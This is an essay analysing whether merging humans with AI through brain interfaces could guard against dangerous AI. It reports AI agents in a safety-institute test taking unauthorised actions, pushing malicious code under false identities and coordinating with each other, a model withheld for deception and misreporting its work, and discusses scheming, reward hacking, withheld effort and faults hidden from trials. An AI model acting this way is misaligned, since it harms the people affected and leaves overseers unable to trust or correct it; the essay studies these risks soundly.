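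In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could answer a real research question without help. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and additional credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

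The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. This surprised many of the researchers' colleagues, since nine of eleven had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The research was poor. The original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors', but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent.

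Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

These results fit supervised research quite well. If a neuroscientist chose the hypothesis and decided when to abandon it, an agent could do much of the remaining computer work. Brain interfaces are slower to study than AI, though, because an agent can run a software experiment in an hour, while a new electrode must be tested in living tissue for months. But much of interface engineering may be less open-ended than producing a paper for a leading conference.

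Biology provides a more favourable but disputed example. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeated DNA sequences beside an unusual enzyme gene, an arrangement resembling the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic said that its scientists contributed only the initial instructions and the laboratory experiments.

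Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had used Claude regularly and shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic denied training Claude on users' conversations and said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that the company used his work.

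The dispute matters for judging whether Claude can discover things, but less for the dependency premise. Even on Anthropic's account, people set the task and did the experiments, so this was supervised research. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results were interesting but preliminary. The agents demonstrably sifted a huge collection of genes in less than a day, which Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months. That kind of search could help engineers find molecules or materials for a new sensor, but it is much less clear that it could reveal how to write an idea into a brain.

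### How far the circle opens

The circularity objection doesn't apply to decoding, because narrow models already do it and nobody needs to trust their intentions. The objection is also much weaker for sensors and materials if supervised agents are enough to develop them. A human team would then build the interface using AI of roughly the present kind. The team would need good ways to check the AI's designs, but it wouldn't first need an AI that was safe at the level of a superhuman scientist.

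Writing to the brain is the task most likely to make the circularity objection apply again. If human researchers and their agents can't work out how the brain represents ideas, people will need a more capable AI to do it, and the trust premise applies in full to that AI. A plan also depends more on advanced AI the less time it allows. One that can wait fifty years for the interface may need no advanced AI, but Musk wants merging as protection against an AI that he expects much sooner, so his plan depends more on the kind of AI it is supposed to guard against.

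The argument about the partner AI would still apply even if people built the interface entirely by themselves. During their 72-hour visit, Neuralink's engineers let the participant start an AI agent by thinking the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. Narrow models decoded his words, and then Grok, a far more general AI from Musk's company xAI, carried out the task on his computer by itself.

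## How far the AI that builds the interface must be trusted

The trust premise is that people can rely on a brain interface only if the AI that builds it is already safe. How plausible this is depends on how many of three jobs that AI does: designing the interface, decoding the user's words, and acting on them. The man who started Grok by thinking "Hey Neuralink" depended on AI only for the last two.

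### Designer, decoder and partner

An AI that only designs the device hands over drawings, a list of materials and perhaps some software. Engineers can then build the device, and surgeons can test it in animals and then in a few volunteers, without the AI. The finished design doesn't change, so test results from one copy apply to the next. The people testing the device need to trust the AI about as much as a car maker trusts a supplier whose parts it inspects on arrival.

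A decoder runs for as long as the patient uses the implant. Patients notice many of its mistakes because the wrong word appears on the screen, but someone who can't speak may need the same decoder to report them. Engineers also retrain decoders on new recordings, so a trial of one version is only partial evidence about the next. If the software also chooses how to stimulate the brain, as in Parkinson's implants that adjust their own stimulation, a mistake can affect the patient before anyone has noticed it.

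Patients need a narrow model to be reliable, but it doesn't need good intentions. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* groups clinical interfaces, which doctors supervise, with pacemakers and cochlear implants rather than consumer wearables. It is hard to see how the billions of healthy users Musk hopes for could get the same supervision.

The partner must be trusted much more than the designer or the decoder. It is a general system, and nobody can list its outputs in advance, because the purpose of merging is to have it contribute ideas the person would not have had alone. A trial could establish that the link carries those ideas accurately, but not that the ideas are good or that the AI offers them for the person's benefit. The company could also replace the partner with a more capable model without surgery, and the trial would then have tested a different AI from the one in use.

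A designer therefore has to be safe for its task, while a partner has to be safe at its level of capability, including in situations that nobody has tested. The circularity objection relies on the second, stricter meaning of "safe" throughout. The trust premise is very plausible if the builder will also be the partner. But if the builder only draws up plans, the premise is true only if people have no good way of their own to check them.

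### What write access changes

Shulman (2023) warned specifically against giving an untrusted AI "read-write access" to people's brains. In the same comment, he suggested that interfaces might be important for changing people's motivations. A device that could do this could also change them for a bad purpose.

niplav argues that people have less protection against an AI with electrodes than against the advertisers and politicians who already try to change their minds. On this account, humans have some resistance to manipulation through speech and text because they evolved among other humans who tried to manipulate them, but they never had to withstand an opponent that could act on their neurons directly. A person can doubt an argument or ask a friend about it, but those defences depend on recognising that the argument came from someone else.

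niplav concludes that an AI with write access would be more likely to succeed in taking control of a person and using them to act in the world. One common source of reassurance about dangerous AI is that it would at first be confined to computers, with only indirect contact with anything outside. Connecting it to a human brain would weaken that reassurance. Limiting the connection to a few bits and a few brain regions might not be enough either, because niplav thinks the brain isn't divided into separate modules that would contain the damage. It would also make the connection less useful.

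This is an argument from evolution, and niplav cites no experiment on how well a brain resists this kind of interference. Existing devices are also far too crude to pose the full problem.

But merging requires a much more precise device. A link that could deliver an idea in a form the brain can use could also deliver an idea that the person would have rejected on hearing it. Engineers can't build the first ability without the second, because the two differ only in what the AI sends. The risk from an untrustworthy AI therefore grows with the benefit that advocates want, and anyone who controlled the link, including a government, would have the same power over the user.

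In niplav's view, read-only access would remove this danger, except that the AI could learn about human psychology more quickly. The person would still see and hear what the AI produced, so it could still try to persuade them by ordinary means, perhaps with more skill. People already face a version of this risk whenever they use a chatbot.

### Checking the device instead of the designer

The main reply to the trust premise is that people often rely on products without trusting the manufacturer, because someone has tested them. If an AI had designed the threads that retracted in Neuralink's first patient, the company's engineers could have dealt with the problem in the same way.

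Animal tests can show whether a device overheats, corrodes, causes bleeding or sets off seizures. They reveal less about changes in thinking, because a monkey can't report that an idea doesn't feel like its own. Human volunteers can report this, and starting with only a few limits how many get hurt. Independent reviewers can rebuild the device from the drawings, repeat the tests on their own equipment and reject any component whose purpose nobody can explain.

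Developers can also start with a read-only device, which mainly limits the harm from faults rather than detecting them. If the decoder fails, the patient gets the wrong word, but their brain is unchanged apart from the effects of surgery. A team could use such a device to gain confidence in the electrodes, the operation and the decoder before enabling the device to write to the brain. Merging with an AI would still require that further step.

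The value of a human trial depends heavily on its size. As an illustration, suppose that an implant has a fault that strikes each user with probability p, and that one user's chance doesn't affect another's. The probability that it appears at least once among n trial patients is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the fault affects 1% of users, an invented rate that doesn't describe any real device, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, among 50 patients and about 95% among 300. Among 30 patients, roughly the number who had Neuralink's implant by late 2026, it would be only 26%.

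A small trial without any problems is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even a fault that affects almost 6% of users has a 5% chance of not appearing among 50 patients. A fault that affects 1% is easier to miss, and would harm 10,000 people if a company sold the device to a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare fault at least once, a trial needs about 3/p patients, where p is the fraction of users affected. A fault that affects one user in a thousand therefore requires a trial of about 3,000.

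Seeing a fault once may not be enough, since doctors could mistake a single seizure or episode of depression for a coincidence. The chance of at least two cases among 300 patients is about 80%, compared with 95% for at least one. The formula also leaves out time. If damage takes five years to develop, a one-year trial will miss it however many people take part, and only following the patients for longer would reveal it.

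Any new implant has these difficulties. They make testing slow and expensive, but they don't require anyone to trust the designer. The trust premise is therefore too strong for accidental faults. People can rely on a device from an AI they wouldn't otherwise trust, as long as they run the tests themselves and have enough patients and time.

### Faults that are not accidents

The calculation assumes that the fault is as likely to appear during the trial as afterwards. This is often true of accidental faults, since a weak weld is no less likely to fail when someone is studying it, but it might not be true of an intended fault. If a designer meant a fault to stay inactive during trials, its probability in the trial would be zero. The chance of seeing it at least once would then be 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ, which is zero for every n, so a larger trial would provide no protection against it.

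In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith illustrates the same difficulty with an ordinary employee. A manager's checks may catch every bug a programmer introduces by mistake but miss the ones the programmer is trying to hide. Those checks are good enough if the manager also has reason to believe the programmer isn't hiding anything. Carlsmith calls examining the work itself "output-focused" evaluation, and examining whoever or whatever produced it "process-focused" evaluation. Most real checking combines the two, and has to rely more on one when the other is weaker.

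For implants, this makes the trust premise more exact. People need evidence about the builder's motives to the extent that their checks on the device would miss a deliberate fault. Chemical and mechanical tests of a simple part, such as a platinum wire, may leave very little to trust. A large neural network that decides how to stimulate the brain requires much more trust, because nobody can read through it and confirm what it will do in every situation.

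An AI can also fail in ways that are between accident and sabotage. Carlsmith's examples include "reward hacking", in which an AI cheats to get a good evaluation, and sycophancy, in which it plays to the evaluators' biases. An AI rewarded for good trial results might, without any hostile purpose, produce an implant that does very well on everything the trial measures but badly on something it doesn't, such as how tired the user is after a day. Independent reviewers can reduce this risk by choosing some of the measurements without consulting the AI.

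The risk of deliberate faults depends on how likely the builder is to be *scheming*, that is, secretly working against people in pursuit of power while appearing to cooperate. In 2025, Carlsmith thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. He also found it plausible that the first AIs able to do expert research wouldn't scheme by default, since developers might train them in ways similar to those models and could give them limited tasks with short-term goals. But he has met people who believe that any AI doing science at the level of the best humans would scheme unless someone prevented it.

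If those people are right, the trust premise matters a great deal for any interface that requires autonomous research AI. It matters less if supervised agents are enough, because people can divide the project into modest tasks, such as comparing coatings or simulating how heat spreads through tissue. An AI doesn't need long-term aims of its own to do these tasks, and it probably doesn't need to know much about the wider project.

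Carlsmith considers using an AI that might be scheming. He finds the idea frightening and would want strong checks on everything the AI produced, along with measures to prevent it from doing harm in other ways. He would accept this only temporarily, to produce research that makes it possible to rule out scheming in later systems. A good electrode would not help rule out scheming.

A scheming AI might also withhold its best work. People can learn from tests that an implant is worse than they hoped, but can't easily tell whether the AI could have designed a better one. Holding back in this way would delay the interface without making it more dangerous.

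### Whether a device is easier to check than a theory

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. Some fields have a number that everyone wants to increase. In "normal science", which includes biology and neuroscience, researchers have to interpret experiments, but new data and mathematics limit their disagreements. In "conceptual" research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can evaluate work only by thinking and arguing about it. He expects AI to be hardest to use safely for conceptual research, because people have a much weaker record of agreeing on which work is good in that kind of research.

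Much of a brain interface is easier to check than a theory of how to align a superintelligence. Anyone with the right instruments can measure the interface's bits per second, error rate and temperature, and whether the tissue heals around the electrode is a question for normal science. The alignment theory may be untestable until someone builds a superintelligence, when a mistake could be fatal. Carlsmith is generally less worried about evaluating many other safety-related uses of AI, including enhancing human researchers, than about evaluating alignment research.

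A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasted alignment with research that makes AI more capable. Developers can measure capabilities objectively, even by a company's revenue, and can try again after a failure. The reader thought that alignment ultimately rests on human judgement, which may be faulty, and may not allow a second attempt. An implant trial resembles capabilities research because the team can stop and correct the design after a failure, though that failure may be a disaster for the patient. This advantage shrinks once millions of people have the same device and a single update can reach all of them.

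Much alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, and these are far quicker than tests in living tissue. Researchers can also look inside a model and change it. Neuroscientists, as Carlsmith points out, have much poorer access to the brain, which is one reason their field moves more slowly.

Some questions about merging are conceptual, so even perfect hardware wouldn't answer them. Suppose that after a year with a partner AI, a woman changes her career, her politics and her opinion of the AI. She says she is thinking more clearly than ever. The engineers can confirm that every signal arrived as the AI sent it, but they can't determine by any measurement whether she changed her own mind or the AI changed it for her. They can't rely on her approval either, because her judgement is in doubt. To avoid this problem, a team would have to know beforehand that the partner AI was trustworthy.

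Even where the questions are easy, the usual methods may fail against deliberate sabotage. Carlsmith notes that human evaluation has a good record in biology and physics, but that these fields have rarely had to withstand much sabotage. Medical regulators have dealt with dishonest companies, but not with a designer that might understand the device better than any of its examiners. A second AI could help examine the device, but Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far such help can extend human judgement. He doubts that a crowd of untrained workers could assess new work in string theory, even with AI assistance.

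### How trustworthy the systems of 2026 are

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents running on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

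In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an AI agent acting against a real person in a sustained, potentially deceptive way without being specifically instructed to deceive.

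The case resembles the situation in the trust premise because an AI offered people a product with a harmful part. A human reviewer examined the code, became suspicious and refused to approve it, which supports the view that people can check work without trusting its author. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

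The rate of 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often AI misbehaves in ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and customers can't buy the models in that form. Some instructions were faulty and led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that its actions were real.

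One of AISI's explanations is still relevant to a builder AI. The agent was trying to complete its task, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks encourage models to break rules to find a solution. An interface good enough for merging would be extremely hard to build. But in some runs the agent misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so an easier task might not prevent this.

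AISI's agents also affected one another. One left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used material it had left. A team that wanted one AI to review another's implant design would need to keep the two apart, and couldn't assume that the review was independent.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off for developers, who want a model to stay within its instructions but also to keep working when it meets an obstacle.

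The decision shows that a company can find such problems and act on them before release. It also suggests that newer models are not always more trustworthy. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had described that model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The next version was more capable but less reliable in both areas Jain named. An interface company that had carefully checked one model would have to check the next one from scratch.

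Anthropic's own assessments are more favourable. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, and says that Anthropic had judged Claude Fable 5, an earlier and more capable model, to pose very low alignment risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September, as "low". Anthropic is judging its own products, however, and a model that poses low risk in its present uses might not be low-risk if it had access to someone's brain.

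Systems like these could already help to design an implant under supervision. Because a model may report its own actions inaccurately, people would have to keep the test records themselves and repeat any important result. The evidence has little bearing on decoders, which are much narrower models, and is least encouraging for partners. When an agent on a laptop acts without permission, the user can see what it has done and close the program, but in Musk's version of merging, the user might never realise that the AI had done something they could have refused.

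## Whether the interface could arrive in time

People can use an implant from a designer they don't trust if they test it thoroughly first, but testing takes time. According to the lateness premise, they won't have that time, because the danger from an unsafe builder arrives before the interface. One reader of *We have to Upgrade* thought that by the time AIs had found a way to add even ten IQ points to alignment researchers' brains, "we're already dead".

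### The timing condition

For merging to work as a safeguard, engineers have to build and test the interface and get it to enough people after a capable builder AI appears and before humans lose control. Let W be the length of that window in years. AI can speed up some of the work. Let C be the number of years this part would take without AI, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. The other part takes F years however good the AI is, because it consists of things like waiting for tissue to heal. The interface arrives in time if

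F + C/s ≤ W.

AI must therefore speed up the first part by at least

s = C/(W − F).

If F is as long as W, or longer, no speed-up is enough.

*We have to Upgrade* guessed in 2023 that upgrading humans, perhaps through devices like Neuralink's, would take about 15 years, with "very big error bars." It also guessed that AGI would arrive in three or four years and that people would lose control of it two or three years later. This is one person's old forecast, used here only as an illustration.

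At the midpoint of each range, AGI arrives after 3.5 years and people lose control after 6. By the time AGI arrives, engineers have done 3.5 years of a 15-year project. They then have 2.5 years to do the remaining 11.5 years of work, so if AI can help with all of it, the work has to go 11.5/2.5 = 4.6 times faster.

Suppose trials and healing take two years that nobody can shorten. The other 9.5 years of work must then fit into six months, so it has to go 19 times faster. If trials and healing take 2.5 years, they fill the whole window, and the interface would be too late however fast an AI did the rest.

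Near this limit, small changes in how long people are forecast to keep control greatly change the speed-up required. If they kept control for three years after AGI, the top of the author's range, the required speed-up would fall from 19 to 9.5. If they kept it for two, the interface could not arrive in time. Nobody can predict a loss of control to within six months, so 19 is no use as a forecast. The calculation is more useful for comparing remedies. Doubling the speed-up from 19 to 38 would save only three months, while shortening the trials by a year would save a year.

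### What AI could speed up

The two years for trials and healing are an assumption. Another reader of the post expected that, even with prototypes that reliably made chimpanzees much more intelligent, it would take 15 years to adapt the prototypes, complete the ethical reviews and run human trials. If so, humans would have to keep control for 12.5 years longer than the post predicts. The reader gave no evidence for the 15 years, and a government that feared for its survival might move much faster than an ordinary regulator. AI could also help doctors run larger trials and analyse the results sooner, though it couldn't make slow damage appear any earlier.

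A desperate team might skip most of the trials to save time, but an advocate of merging who proposes this has to answer the trust premise instead. People could accept shorter trials from a builder they had good reason to trust, but by the redundancy premise, they would then no longer need merging as a safeguard.

Someone else in the discussion suggested avoiding surgery. High-end sensors outside the skull would read the brain, and a computer would adjust what the person saw and heard in response. With no wound to heal, F might be quite small. But such a system can write to the brain only through the eyes and ears, so it isn't merging in the strong sense.

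There is little evidence about how large a speed-up to expect. The LessWrong author's estimates for Merge Labs' technology, at least ten years with AI's help and thirty without, imply a factor of three at most. The speed-up of AI research itself is better studied. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

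So AI has roughly doubled the pace in a field where many experiments take hours, and nobody has shown anything like a 19-fold speed-up in one that depends on surgery. A future AI might well achieve it. But an AI that could do 19 years of neuroscience in one year would probably speed up AI research at least as much, since software experiments don't have to wait for subjects to heal. More capable systems, and the danger they bring, would then arrive sooner, so an advocate who assumes a more capable AI to get the interface earlier also shortens W.

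A weaker AI that arrives earlier is a more promising builder. The plan in *Biological superintelligence* depends partly on the hope that the approach to AGI will be slow and smooth, with AI that is smarter than GPT-4 but short of AGI speeding up science. If, in the illustration, such an AI appeared a year before AGI and was good enough to build the interface, the window would be 3.5 years, with 12.5 years of work left. Setting aside two years for trials leaves 10.5 years of work to finish in 1.5 years. The extra year therefore reduces the required speed-up from 19 to 7, although a speed-up of 7 would also be harder for a weaker AI to achieve.

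Human engineers could also do more of the work before AGI arrives. A reader of *We have to Upgrade* thought brain interfaces were unusually well suited to this because they can make a profit and because governments could fund them as they once funded the Manhattan Project. In the best case, only the trials would be left when AGI appeared, and two years of trials would just fit into a 2.5-year window.

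### An extra year or two

The other way to satisfy the condition is to lengthen the window. A reader who had left a neuroscience PhD to work on AI safety thought this was the better use of effort, because the same work would add more time to human control than it would cut from enhancement research. This reader wanted a delay of about 20 years. Even two years would make a large difference if they came after the builder AI appeared. The table gives the speed-up AI would have to provide in the 2023 illustration.

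| Time for trials and healing | Window of 2.5 years | Window of 4.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 years | 19 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 years | No speed-up is enough | 4.5 |

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a delay of about this length, though not for a halt to training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (Amodei 2026). He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace among companies in democratic countries, and finally among governments worldwide.

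Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the two best-known advocates of merging, both support slowing AI down. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Altman as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk also expressed support. However, Alberto also reports that President Trump refused and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

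How much a slowdown helps depends on when it happens. If the two extra years come before AGI, engineers can use them to work at the ordinary pace, but they still have only 2.5 years after AGI. The required speed-up is then 7.5/0.5 = 15, compared with 3.8 if the delay comes after AGI. Merging therefore requires people to allow an AI good enough to build the interface and then hold back anything more dangerous for several years.

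The measures Amodei has since proposed would delay AI by months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The restriction covers AI research, so engineers could presumably still use the model to design implants during that period.

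Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled how much this rule would delay two milestones. An AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later, though both figures are very uncertain. If the first AI built the interface and people lost control when the second arrived, the window would grow only by the difference between the delays, 1.5 to 3 months. In the illustration, the required speed-up would fall from 19 to between 13 and 15. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, which by the same reasoning would add about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

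Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. A merging plan that depends on a window of 4.5 years therefore needs more time than he is proposing in practice, although his original "year or two" would have come close. A halt lasting decades would be a different plan, because people could enhance themselves before a dangerous AI builder existed.

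### The forecasts of 2026

The 2023 post put AGI in 2026 or 2027. Forecasters have since used more precise milestones. One is the "automated coder", which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave median dates for this milestone of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland, meaning that each thought it as likely as not to be reached by his date.

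An automated coder might not be good at building interfaces. It could write a decoder, but it might have little knowledge of how the brain represents an idea, and it couldn't shorten a clinical trial. The 2023 estimate is that the interface would be ready in 2038 without help from AGI. Even if the automated coder arrives only in 2030, about eight years of work would remain, and much of that work isn't programming.

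The group has moved its forecasts earlier since April. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario of very rapid progress, and found that actual progress was roughly 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. According to the update, the forecasts assume AI will advance as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown by governments or companies.

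*Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports a unanimous forecast, made in November after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the forecasters, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

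Other people who take the danger seriously are less sure of the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 not far below 50%. The post also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

If any of these people are roughly right, a merging interface that depends on an AI of this kind will almost certainly arrive too late. Doctors may still be following the patients in Neuralink's pivotal trial when AI companies automate their own research, and nobody expects that device to merge a person with AI.

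In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the fast forecasts are badly wrong. He compares them with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that it manages much shorter tasks in messy real work than on benchmarks. The length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's measurements imply. If he is right, that is a reason to expect the danger later. This wouldn't clearly help merging, though, because an AI that struggles with messy research would also be bad at building the interface. The delay would help most if people could build it with the AI they already have.

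Some forecasts are later by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives 2050 as its expert panel's median year for AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. That would leave human engineers 24 years, which would be ample for the interface in *We have to Upgrade* but not quite enough on the LessWrong author's thirty-year estimate. It is far short of the half-century that the historical trend implies for recording from a million neurons.

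If AGI arrives late, the lateness premise is weaker because the danger also comes later. The dependency premise is weaker too, because people would have several decades in which they could build the interface with narrow models and supervised agents, and they might never need a more capable builder. The two premises therefore tend to hold or fail together. The circularity objection is strongest if AGI comes soon, which is also when people have the most urgent reason to want protection from it.

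Relying on 2050 would be rash. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI might escape human control long before it could do that. The panel's record is another reason for caution. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while superforecasters, who have the best record in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. Eighteen months of errors in one direction don't prove that a forecast for 2050 is wrong, but they make it a poor basis for a safeguard.

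thezvi advises people not to rely on any plan that assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or on one that fails if it arrives later. Merging through an advanced interface is at best a plan for the later dates.

### How many people need the link

To meet the timing condition, the interface must reach enough people, and how many is enough depends on what they are supposed to do with it.

If the purpose is to help a few researchers solve alignment, those researchers could volunteer for the trial. Spreading the device would then take no extra time, but the researchers would still need time to do their work. If that takes R years, the condition becomes F + C/s + R ≤ W. With a window of 2.5 years and two years of trials, even an instantaneous design would leave only six months for research, unless they made useful discoveries during the trial. Shulman, commenting on *We have to Upgrade*,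 thought cognitive enhancement could help with alignment if it were available at scale before AGI. He expected it to help mainly through better early decisions, such as aligning the first AGI successfully, because enhanced people could keep up with AGI for only a few weeks or months.

A safeguard for decision-makers might need even fewer devices. In Shulman's example, American and Chinese leaders use brain interfaces to verify that each is telling the truth about an AGI treaty. The devices would only need to read from the brain, and if the treaty held, it would leave more time to develop interfaces for everyone else. But each leader would have to trust the other side's device, and probably let a foreign government inspect their brain. The treaty would also have to bind the companies that train AI, whose staff would have no implants.

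Musk's version requires billions of people to merge, because its political safeguard is that no single merged person can dominate the rest. Going from Neuralink's 30 or so participants to a billion users takes about 25 doublings. That would take 25 years if the number doubled every year. To get there in 2.5 years, the number would have to double about every five weeks, starting before anyone had finished testing the device. AI could design better surgical robots and the factories to make them, but each user would still need an operation and time to recover.

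Numbers alone would not make a billion linked people safe. If one developer without implants lost control of a sufficiently capable AI, the linked people would still have to find out and stop the AI.

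## What merging adds once a trustworthy AI exists

Even if developers have an AI that is safe at its level of capability and can design a merging interface in time, people may still need merging as a safeguard, contrary to the redundancy premise. They wanted protection from AI in general, and someone will train other AIs after this one.

### The systems that come after the builder

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes an AI developer's position by two levels of capability. The "capability frontier" is the most powerful system the developer has built so far, and the "safety range" extends up to the most powerful system it could build safely. If c is the frontier and s is the top of the safety range, the developer stays out of trouble as long as

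c ≤ s.

A safe builder is evidence that this holds for one developer at one moment. That developer's next model will have a higher c, and the builder's good behaviour does not by itself raise s. Another developer might have a much lower s and not know it. Carlsmith adds that each developer may fear the other will gain an advantage, which gives both a reason to take more risk.

An advocate of merging can therefore accept that the builder is safe and still want protection from later systems. The plan would go roughly like this:

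- **Generation 0.** The builder designs the interface. Engineers test it, and surgeons implant it in a group of alignment researchers and senior officials. The builder may also become their partner AI.
- **Generation 1.** The developer trains a more capable model. The linked researchers plan its safety training, look for signs of deception and judge whether the evidence is good enough to release it. If it isn't, they hold the model back.
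- **Generation 2.** If the new model passes, it redesigns the interface and perhaps replaces the builder as partner. The researchers then use the improved link to examine its successor, and repeat this with every model that follows.
- **Other developers, throughout.** The linked people publish safety methods that anyone can use, help governments test foreign models, negotiate limits on training and prepare defences in case an AI escapes. They can't inspect a model whose owner refuses to show it to them.

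Carlsmith names three things that keep a developer within its safety range: progress in making AI safe, accurate evaluation of risk, and restraint in building AI. Better thinking could plausibly help with the first two. Restraint also requires authority, because a chief executive can overrule even a brilliant researcher who has an implant.

A simple model shows what this plan could be worth. Let q be the chance that a generation is unsafe and gets released anyway when only ordinary people check it, and let dₙ be the fraction of such releases that linked people would prevent at generation n. If the generations are independent, the chance of getting through N of them without a bad release is

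P = (1 − q(1 − d₁)) × (1 − q(1 − d₂)) × … × (1 − q(1 − d_N)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that q is 5% and there are ten generations. Without linked people, P is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, even though the builder was perfectly safe. If linked people prevented half of the bad releases in every generation, P would rise to 78%. But if they prevented half in the first generation and that share halved with each later generation as AI drew ahead of them, P would rise only to 63%.

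A lot of danger can thus remain even if the AI that builds the interface is safe, contrary to the redundancy premise. The extent to which merging would reduce that danger depends on how long the people linked to AI remain useful.

### Human values by default

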